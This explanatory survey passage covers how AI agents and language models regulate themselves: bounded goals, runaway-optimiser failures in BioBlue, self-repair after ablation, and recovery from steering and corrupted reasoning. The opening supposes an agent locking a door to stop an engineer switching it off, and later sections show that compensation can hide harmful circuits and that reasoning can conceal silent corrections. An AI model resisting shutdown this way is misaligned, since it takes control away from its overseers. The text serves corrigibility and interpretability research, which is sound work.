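If deviations stop counting while the agent is off, as assumed above, it loses little by being interrupted. But a designer who wants the water bath to stay warm might make them count. Suppose an engineer plans to switch off the bath's controller for ten minutes, and the water will cool by 1° per minute. Ignoring discounting, the deviations add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If the agent could stop the engineer by locking a door, and lost 5 on some other goal by doing so, it would be 50 better off. It could learn to lock the door by anticipating the deviations, as the simulated animal learned to shiver at the bell.

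An agent rewarded for keeping water within a temperature range might prepare for a power cut in a harmless way, such as heating the water in advance. If its goal is to have a certain number of boxes in place, and the boxes will stay there on their own, ten minutes without power has almost no effect on that goal. Interruptions therefore do more damage to goals that need constant work, such as running a ventilator or a power grid, than to goals that stay satisfied on their own.

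If deviations stop counting when the agent is switched off, the designer has the opposite problem. An agent at its set point that expects to be pushed away from it would do better to be switched off first, and might try to make that happen.

Pihlakas suggests adding goals such as having little impact and leaving people free to choose, which would increase the penalty for locking the door. But in a sum of squares, the agent can trade these goals off against everything else, so whether it locks the door depends on the numbers the designer chose. Bounded goals have the advantage of limiting how much an agent can gain by resisting its operators, but a small gain is enough if resisting has little downside. Removing the incentive altogether is part of the wider problem of corrigibility.

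### Language models and two quantities

An agent could also be given bounded goals correctly and still fail to pursue them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They did most of the work at a nine-day hackathon.

The tests are very simple. In the easiest, each message gives the model the current level of one quantity in its simulated body, and the model replies with how many potatoes to eat. The level also changes at random. A harder version has two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The model can raise a quantity by eating, but if one is too high, it can only wait for it to fall. In another test, the model harvests potatoes that regrow more slowly if it takes too many. In the last, the model divides up to ten units per step between two totals. Each extra unit earns less reward as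 its total grows, so an even split earns the most.

Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each test. The prompt explained the task, and the model saw its reward after every step and the full history of its earlier replies.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity near a target | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Regrowing potatoes | Often harvested too little, in needless cycles | Harvested too much |
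| Two quantities near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Two totals with shrinking rewards | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded when told to balance them |

A very short program could manage two quantities by eating whatever is missing from each and otherwise eating nothing. GPT-4o-mini did roughly this for 41 steps in one trial. Then it began eating at every step for the second quantity, which was already above its target and ended 227 above it. In another trial, its portions rose in steps of 5 from 15 to 35, then kept rising with a few interruptions until they reached 325. The quantity those portions added to ended 10,978 above its target of 100.

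The model also made partial recoveries. In a third trial, the second quantity was 48 above its target at step 62. The model ate almost nothing for that quantity over the next few steps, and the excess fell to 31. Then the model started eating 5 at a time, and the quantity finished 131 above target. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually don't recover once they have started to run away. Every message gave the model the current levels, but it made no lasting correction as the deviation grew.

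How often this happened is unclear. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish the logs but no failure rates, and the readme of the code, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives only an overall verdict for each model and test. They argue that averages would hide the failures, which start at different steps and sometimes affect one quantity and sometimes the other. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but they could still have counted the failed trials. With ten trials per test, this count would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

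#### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the models' behaviour "runaway-optimiser-like" and offer several explanations. One is that training may simply add up the scores for different goals. Under a plain sum, 10 units of one thing and none of another score the same as 5 of each, so training wouldn't discourage the lopsided result. If we add the square roots instead, the lopsided result scores 3.2 and the balanced one 4.5. They suggest training models on rewards that favour balance in this way.

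Another explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its own recent replies. I find this more plausible, at least for the most extreme trial. Portions of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 look like a number sequence, which language models are good at continuing. A system that maximised its reward would have stopped, because eating past the target made the reward worse. The revised abstract of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, though it leaves open why the problem appears only when there are two goals.

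An easy test would be to delete the history, which the model doesn't need because each message contains the current levels. If the runaway eating stopped, the pattern in the model's earlier replies would be the likely cause, and a shorter memory might be enough to fix it. If the eating continued, the training explanation would look stronger.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* proposes a follow-up that would use a common measure of over-optimisation and look for ways to reduce it. This would at least provide the missing rates.

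The nearest recent evidence comes from a different task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where language models manage a simulated share portfolio. They are instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while messages in the simulation press them to do the opposite. In one experiment, each model took over after GPT-4o-mini had made the first 30 steps. Models without a separate reasoning stage typically picked up some of the earlier drift from the goal, while reasoning models generally recognised the right goal. This fits the idea that a history of bad actions encourages more of them, and suggests that reasoning models might do better on *BioBlue*. But the portfolio task has a single goal to maximise, so it doesn't test whether a model stops when it has enough of something.

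## How language models compensate when a component is removed

The language models in *BioBlue* had information showing that they were far off target but made no lasting correction. Within a single prediction, though, a language model often compensates for a missing component. If a researcher removes an attention head that helped predict the right word, other heads and feed-forward blocks change their output, and the model often still predicts that word.

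Researchers disagree about how language models compensate when a component is removed. Some describe backup components that activate when the main ones fail. Others have more recently proposed that the main components were already suppressing others, so removing them ends the suppression rather than activating a backup.

### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Each logit is computed from the residual stream, a sum that includes each component's output, so researchers can calculate how much each component contributed to the logit. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the right answer's logit. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher removes the component and lets the later layers respond.

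Take a head with a direct effect of 2. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the right answer's logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up 1.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define compensation in this way:

$$\text{compensation} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.8 - (-2) = 1.2$$

If the logit had fallen by 3 instead, the result would be −1. That would be breakage rather than repair, because later components depended on the head and performed worse without it.

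The formula gives little information about early layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers build on their output. Nearly all the evidence on compensation therefore concerns the middle and late layers.

The result also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's output. Zero ablation leaves the output out of the sum. If one number in the output is usually around 5, this sets it to 0, a value the later layers may never have received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many texts, so the number becomes about 5. This keeps what is common to all texts and drops what was specific to this one. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on some other text, which might give 4 or 7. These values are realistic but vary from draw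 to draw, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the results over replacements from 15 other prompts.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", not the repeated name "John". They found three attention heads, the "name movers", that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, the model still mostly produced the right name, because other heads, which they called "backup name movers", started copying it instead.

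In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the eight known backups compensate when all three name movers are removed. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing the name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct effect on it rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for this compensation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so it can favor networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

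"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect on the output would predict. McGrath et al. had expected at least as much damage, since the removal could also disrupt later layers. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was removed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it might still encourage it.

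They also found late feed-forward blocks that lower the score of the leading answer. When an attention layer that had promoted that answer was removed, these blocks lowered its score by less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show how these responses differ. In one version, a component adds 2 and a later one erases it by adding −2, for a total of 0. When the first component is removed, the later one has nothing to erase and adds nothing, so the total is still 0. In the other version, the first component adds 2 and the later one adds nothing, for a total of 2. When the first is removed, the later one adds 2 in its place, so the total is still 2. The output stays the same in both versions, but only the second version preserves something the model was using.

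### Common, partial and noisy

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation in ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The models compensated to some degree for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but this usually restored only part of the lost effect.

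Compensation for the same head also varied widely between tokens. It could be close to zero on one token and more than make up for the loss of the head on another, so that the model did better without it. Rushing and Nanda had thought that removing single heads might give cleaner results than removing whole layers, but it did not. They concluded that compensation was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and described two mechanisms.

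The simpler one is normalisation. Before it computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

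If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The model recovers almost 0.2 of the 0.5 it lost, although no other head or neuron changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but offer this only as a rough guide.

Zero ablation distorts the size of the residual stream more than the other methods do. In one head of a small model, Pythia-160M, it shrank the stream on every token examined, while resample ablation did so on 91% of tokens. Zero ablation sometimes raised the right answer's logit even when the head had been helping.

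In the other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe, neurons stop erasing a signal. If a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward block compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that helped varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

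These findings don't explain why models can compensate for missing heads, since nobody removes heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues guessed that training sometimes breaks components, which would make spares useful. Rushing and Nanda suggested that each layer improves on a draft answer in the residual stream, so when a head's usual contribution is missing, a later head supplies it. Some of their evidence fits this idea. When they added certain heads' own output to those heads' input, the heads wrote less, as if the job were already done. But heads that do very basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have any replacement.

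### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A backup that does almost nothing in the intact model is hard to find because removing it changes almost nothing, just like removing an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish the two.

Conditional Co-Ablation measures the effect of removing each attention head, first from the intact model and then from a model that already lacks its main heads. It ranks the heads by how much the effect grows between the two measurements. The numbers below are invented.

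| Head | Effect of removing it from the intact model | Effect after the main heads have gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| A head that always matters | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| An irrelevant head | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Ranking by either of the first two columns alone would put the head that always matters at the top, and only the growth identifies the backup. The method measures the shift in the model's whole set of predictions, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer.

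Gong and colleagues tested Conditional Co-Ablation on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They compared methods by AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Conditional Co-Ablation scored 0.94. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.60. The best of the other methods that use only the intact model scored 0.67, and the best that uses only the damaged model scored 0.77.

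Only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, so some other heads could still rank near the top of the list even with an AUC of 0.94. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the best intact-model method.

Several checks support the result. When the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the method was not just responding to damage in general. When they kept the normalisation fixed, the AUC rose to 0.98, so normalisation can't be producing the signal. The model also lost a further 0.57 of its margin when they removed the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their normal output.

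The method's results are weaker outside this one circuit. Its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on other groups of heads, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. In eight other models, the heads it selected always restored more of a circuit's response than random heads did, but they restored more than heads already known to do the same job in only five of the eight. The researcher also has to know the main heads in advance.

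### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that backup components have misled researchers because an ablation only measures behavior before and after the intervention. Two measurements can't distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. The team therefore varied the strength of a signal gradually.

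Four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, were asked whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in its claim. In each model, one or two neurons, called the "core", accounted for a little over half of the ability to tell the two statements apart.

The researchers set the core to different doses of its own signal. A dose λ of 1 leaves a core neuron at its normal activation for the statement, and a dose of −1 gives it the activation it has for the partner. A dose of 0 puts it halfway, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. If *m* is the halfway point and Δ is the partner's activation minus the normal one, setting the neuron to any value *v* gives the dose

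$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

If a neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, then *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Zero ablation sets *v* to 0, which is a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron twice as far from neutral as the false statement would, so the later layers receive strong evidence that the statement is false, rather than just losing the neuron's evidence that it is true.

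The other methods have a similar problem. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but for some pairs of statements the dose was as far from 0 as 5.1. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the replacement text. It is near 1, which changes almost nothing, if that text is also a true statement, and near −1 if the text is false.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units supported the model's verdict at each dose. A unit here is a neuron or a similar direction in an attention head's or feed-forward block's output. Between doses of 1 and −1, they found that a unit's contribution *E* was close to a straight line:

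$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term *own* is what the unit contributes from information that doesn't come through the core, and γ is its fixed response to the core. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight. One with a positive γ is called a relay, because it passes on the core's signal and weakens along with it.

A counterweight with *own* = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 at λ = 1, which works against the verdict, and 1 at λ = 0, which supports it. Somebody who saw only these two values might think the unit had switched on to compensate. The next table compares it with a hypothetical unit that does switch on, once the dose falls below 0.25.

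| Dose λ | Counterweight | Unit that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| ½ | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 |

An ablation that happened to be at a dose of 0 would give the same result for both. They differ at a dose of ½, where the counterweight has already lost half of its rise.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a response reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 showed almost no response, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. Units whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes tended to have larger responses, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

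The researchers tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checking its predictions at ½ and −½. The typical prediction missed by 9% of the unit's full range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these units, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the researchers also report that a slightly curved fit predicted the new doses better. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and the equation no longer holds there.

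They also went back to GPT-2 Small and the name-moving task. They varied the signal from two of the three name movers and measured the responses of the ten later heads in the known circuit. Seven followed the equation. All were counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. The strongest by far was a head that Callum McDougall and colleagues had described in 2023, which lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last head's response was curved, but it became straight when the researchers also controlled the strongest head.

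Apart from the ten GPT-2 heads, the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues selected their units because the weights linked them to words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to units with readable labels, not to whole models. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some other component might become active only after an ablation.

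### Release or recruitment?

The dormant-backup and counterweight accounts overlap. A unit with *own* = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core carries no signal. It looks exactly like a dormant backup, and Conditional Co-Ablation should find it, but it follows the counterweight equation at every dose.

A counterweight can also support the right answer, and do so slightly more when the core's signal is removed. One counterweight in Mistral has *own* = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so by the equation it contributes 0.219 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.302 without the core's signal. The GPT-2 backups appear to be of this kind, since as a group they add 0.57 to the margin before any component is removed.

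Gong and colleagues tested the backups by holding them at their normal output after removing the core. This test can't distinguish true backups from units that normally subtract from the core's signal. If a unit normally subtracts 3, holding its output fixed makes it keep subtracting 3 after the core's signal is gone. The answer gets worse, just as it would if the researchers had stopped a true backup from compensating.

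A better test is to remove the responding units along with the main ones. If *own* = 0, a unit contributes nothing once the core's signal is gone, so removing it too does no further harm. In GPT-2 Small, however, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups therefore contribute something of their own that the model depends on once the name movers are gone. "Recruits nothing" is fair if recruiting means activating a hidden mechanism, but it understates what these heads do after the loss.

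In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of response in the same model. They studied the name task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and measured the heads that normally suppress the answer separately from the other components. After they removed ten important heads, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads contributed 0.32 logits by suppressing the answer less, other components added 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the rest.

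Self-repair also varied across six models in the Pythia family, which were trained on the same data in the same order. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. This is partly because the small model normally suppresses its own answer much more, by about 25% of the final margin compared with 5% in the large model, so it has more suppression to release.

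The largest model still has working backups. Removing the important heads did about 0.30 logits more damage in that model when Gupta and colleagues also prevented selected backups from responding. Yet the net response of its attention heads was only 0.07. Other heads may have moved in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the backups' help, though the researchers have not tested this. With twelve billion parameters, the model is small by current standards, and one task can't establish that large models in general compensate less.

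### Is this repair in Ashby's sense?

On either account, this compensation is not ultrastability, because the model's weights stay fixed throughout these experiments and it doesn't cycle through different responses to the removal until one works. Neither account includes a mechanism for checking whether the answer has recovered, which may be why compensation so often falls short or overshoots.

Self-repair isn't quite what a thermostat does either, because it has no feedback loop. While a model predicts one token, information passes through its layers only once. A later head can respond to what an earlier head did, but the result of that response never returns to the later head.

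A counterweight is more like the bigger tank in the thermostat example, which makes the bath less sensitive to any splash. If a core adds 5λ to the right answer's score and a counterweight adds −3λ, together they add 2λ. Removing the core's signal then lowers the score by 2, although the core's direct effect was 5. The score would fall by the same amount in a model with no counterweight and a weaker core that added 2λ. The counterweight has therefore not repaired anything, and the direct effect overstated how useful the core was.

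The backup heads have a better claim, since they restore part of a lost function and so count as self-repair in the broad sense. But they respond to a weak signal whatever its cause. Doses between 1 and −1 keep the core within the range it covers on ordinary text, so a backup would presumably respond the same way to an intact head that had found little evidence. The cellular automaton that regrows a lizard also keeps its weights fixed, but it updates its cells repeatedly, so each update can correct what the last one left undone. A language model can do something similar only over several tokens, as it may when it recovers from steering or corrupted input, the subject of *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026).

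### Why one ablation isn't enough

Safety researchers use ablation to find the parts of a model that produce a behaviour they want to understand or remove. Compensation can mislead them about which parts matter. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the score of a harmful answer, but the rest of the model makes up 1.2 when that head is removed. A second head adds 1, and nothing makes up for its removal. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 0.8, while ablating the second lowers it by 1, so the second looks more important. A team that removed the first head would also find that the rest of the model still produced most of its effect.

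Groups of attention heads can matter even when no single head seems to. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 50 sets of two or more heads that researchers knocked out to produce a target effect. One set, in Llama-2-7B-chat, contained 276 heads. Knocking out any one head in a set was not enough to produce the effect, so testing one head at a time would have missed all 50 sets. Compensation could explain this, but so could many small effects adding up.

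Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how self-repair affects the mapping of a model's circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial compensation, and the errors mostly affect borderline cases. This is reasonable if the goal is a rough map, but less reassuring for someone who wants to be sure that a behaviour is gone, because they need to find the components that do little until the main ones fail.

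Researchers could test this more carefully by comparing each component's total effect with its direct effect. A large gap would suggest that something else is responding. They could then remove the main components, search again for those that have become important, and remove them too. This may take several rounds, since the second group could have backups of its own. A zero ablation could also make a component look more important than it is if it lands at a dose of −2, because it then causes damage beyond removing a signal.

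Compensation can also hide accidental damage. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, then check that it still scores well on tests. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude version of this method to compress ten of the heads that find the right name in the smallest Pythia model. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the final margin fell by only 0.54. A test of the model's answers would have missed about two thirds of the damage because other components compensated for it.

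## How language models recover from corrupted input, steering and their own errors

A language model has no feedback loop within a single prediction, but it does have one over several tokens. If it writes something wrong, the mistake becomes input to its later computations, which may correct it or build on it.

Researchers have tested how well language models recover by damaging the prompt, altering the models' activations while they write, and inserting mistakes into their reasoning. Models recover fairly reliably when the damage is small and the correct information is still nearby. They do much worse with mistakes they made themselves.

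### Damaged prompts

If somebody deletes a few words from a question, a language model often gives the same answer as before. It could have learned this from misspelt and garbled text in its training data. To rule that out, Pranjal Garg and Jacob Beck, in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers from scratch on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. The transformers had attention heads but no feed-forward blocks.

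They then damaged between 10% and 90% of the numbers in new sequences and had the models predict the next one. The larger, ten-layer model still got about half its answers right with 40% of the numbers damaged. So a model can recover from damage without having trained on damaged sequences. The sequences are redundant, which helps. In 2, 4, 9, 8, 10, the 9 is clearly wrong, and the other numbers are enough to show that 12 comes next.

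Garg and Beck also tested five ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted words from questions, replaced words with ones like "the", scrambled spellings or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer choices unchanged. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and irrelevant sentences did the least.

To find where the recovery happens, they ran a model on a damaged sequence and copied in activations from its run on the undamaged version, a few positions at a time. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, a copy at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as a copy at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copies at intact positions had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The ordinary language models followed the same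 pattern.

Much of this shift would probably occur in any transformer. The two runs differ at first mainly at the damaged positions, and the model predicts from the last position, so the difference has to reach that position whether or not the model recovers. Comparing successes with failures is more informative. When the ten-layer model recovered, its vector at the last position pointed in almost the same direction as in the undamaged run, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). When it failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer.

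#### Predicting which prompts will fail

In practice, nobody has an undamaged copy of the prompt to compare with, so Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the damaged prompt alone, using the language model's activations after its first layer. The classifier's average AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Flagging the 10% of prompts it rated riskiest would catch 16% to 33% of all failures.

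This is useful for deciding which prompts to send back for clarification, but it may say little about recovery. The 0.78 comes from prompts with different amounts of damage, and heavily damaged prompts fail more often, so a classifier could do fairly well just by estimating the amount of damage. Other classifiers could distinguish damaged prompts from undamaged ones almost perfectly using the earliest layers.

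Training with damage makes models more robust, as it did for the cellular automata that regrew a lizard. Garg and Beck trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half their numbers damaged. It could then get half its answers right at 90% damage, up from 40% before, and its accuracy on undamaged sequences stayed above 99%. Training with 90% damage cut accuracy on undamaged sequences to 60%. Llama-3-8B, one of the ordinary language models, also improved from such training, but the gains depended on the task and the type of damage.

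### Steering a model off topic

In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's residual stream while it generates text. Unlike a garbled prompt, this disturbance continues for as long as the model is writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used steering to push models off topic and looked for cases where the models returned to the topic.

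The researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. To steer the models, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, often with recognisable topics. Each time, they boosted a feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering. Another language model scored the attempts and marked any point where the answer explicitly started again.

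In one example, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers, but its last attempt was better than its first in only 3.8% of all its steered answers. The four smaller models restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused them. The method doesn't count answers in which the model drifted back on topic without saying so, so the smaller models may be better at recovering than these figures suggest.

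#### Reading the text or sensing the steering?

A model could restart because its activations are abnormal or because it has just written something irrelevant. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered answers and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B with the steering off, as if it had just written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matching test with the steering on. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and restarts can be explained without assuming that the model detects the steering.

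The steering also makes the restarts less successful. About 95% of them worked with the steering off, but only about half with it on.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The first few relevant sentences a model writes might be enough to keep the rest relevant. McKenzie and colleagues tested this using 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted, with the steering on while the model wrote the text they scored.

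| What came before the scored text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Relevant text written without steering, as long as the model's own corrected text | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant text accounts for a bit less than half of the improvement over the first row. The rest may arise because the model's own correction is a more effective reminder than ordinary relevant text, or because restarting involves other processes. Selection could also explain some of the gap. The paper defines these episodes as ones in which the restart worked, so the last row may contain only successes, while the row above it contains whatever the model wrote.

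#### Turning restarts up and down

McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. So the 26 features contribute to restarting, but restarts still happened about three quarters as often without them. Other features could have compensated for their removal, which would hide part of their role.

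Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction.

Fine-tuning had a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of a model going off topic and then correcting itself. They excluded the off-topic text from the training signal so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. Training on more of these examples made the model restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. The team did not try training with the steering switched on, which might have taught the model to cope with it.

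### Mistakes inserted into reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of thought, a series of working steps, before they answer. Researchers can stop such a model partway, edit what it has written and let it continue. Most companies don't allow this with their own models, so the evidence comes mainly from open models that are much less capable than the best current ones.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open models. They chose 600 maths problems that all of the models had solved and interrupted each model's own correct working at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, stating a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times, and counted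 as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

Most models recovered nearly completely from most changes, and results were similar on science and logic problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps.

The models wrote longer reasoning when they recovered, which a test that counts only right answers would not measure. QwQ-32B's reasoning was 16% longer than the original after a wrong step and 167% longer after the Wikipedia paragraph. The smallest model's reasoning was more than seven times as long after the Wikipedia paragraph.

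#### When the whole start is wrong

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found almost the opposite. They inserted a longer piece of unhelpful reasoning before the model had written any of its own. The inserted text contained an incorrect solution, an answer to a slightly different question or reasoning about something else entirely. Accuracy fell in every case, by up to 92% of its original level.

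This happened even though the models could recognise the problem. When Yang and colleagues showed large models the same irrelevant reasoning and asked whether it addressed the question, the models almost always answered correctly. But they tended to continue the reasoning when it was presented as their own. With short irrelevant openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

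The two experiments disturb the models by very different amounts. In von Recum's, a single bad step usually sits among correct ones, which the model can use to recover, much as a cellular automaton fills a hole from the intact cells around it. The models in Yang's experiment have no correct working to return to except what they can rebuild from the question. Von Recum's experiment also used only problems that every model could solve. It most resembles Yang's when the change comes early, which is also when von Recum and colleagues generally found the most damage.

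They also found that recovery depends more on the model that continues the reasoning than on the one that started it. When QwQ-32B took over disturbed reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered 97% of the time. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered 67% of the time, about as often as when it continued its own disturbed reasoning.

#### Corrections that don't appear in the working

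A model can also reach the right answer without correcting its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. In one case, the model carried the mistake through its reasoning and concluded $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18.

The three models from DeepSeek's R1 family corrected the mistake silently in 55% to 78% of runs on school maths problems, and openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% of runs and silently in 20%.

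To test whether the models had memorised the answers, Phan and colleagues tried new problems that had never been public, and the silent corrections continued. To test whether the models were ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again, they hid the question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The corrections still continued. A model could still redo the calculation from numbers left in its reasoning, though that would also be a kind of repair. In all these cases, someone who checked only the reasoning would expect the wrong answer.

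### Why a model's own mistakes are harder

Phan and colleagues also looked at runs in which they inserted nothing. When the reasoning was wrong, the final answer was nearly always wrong too. They report a recovery rate of 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on school maths, but this is a share of all its runs, including those in which the reasoning was correct. The reasoning was wrong in 17.5% of runs, so the model recovered in about 11% of those. The same calculation gives recovery rates between 5% and 9% for the other three models.

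Part of the problem is where the text appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without special training in reasoning the same mistake in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. He measured the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when it is the user's}}$$

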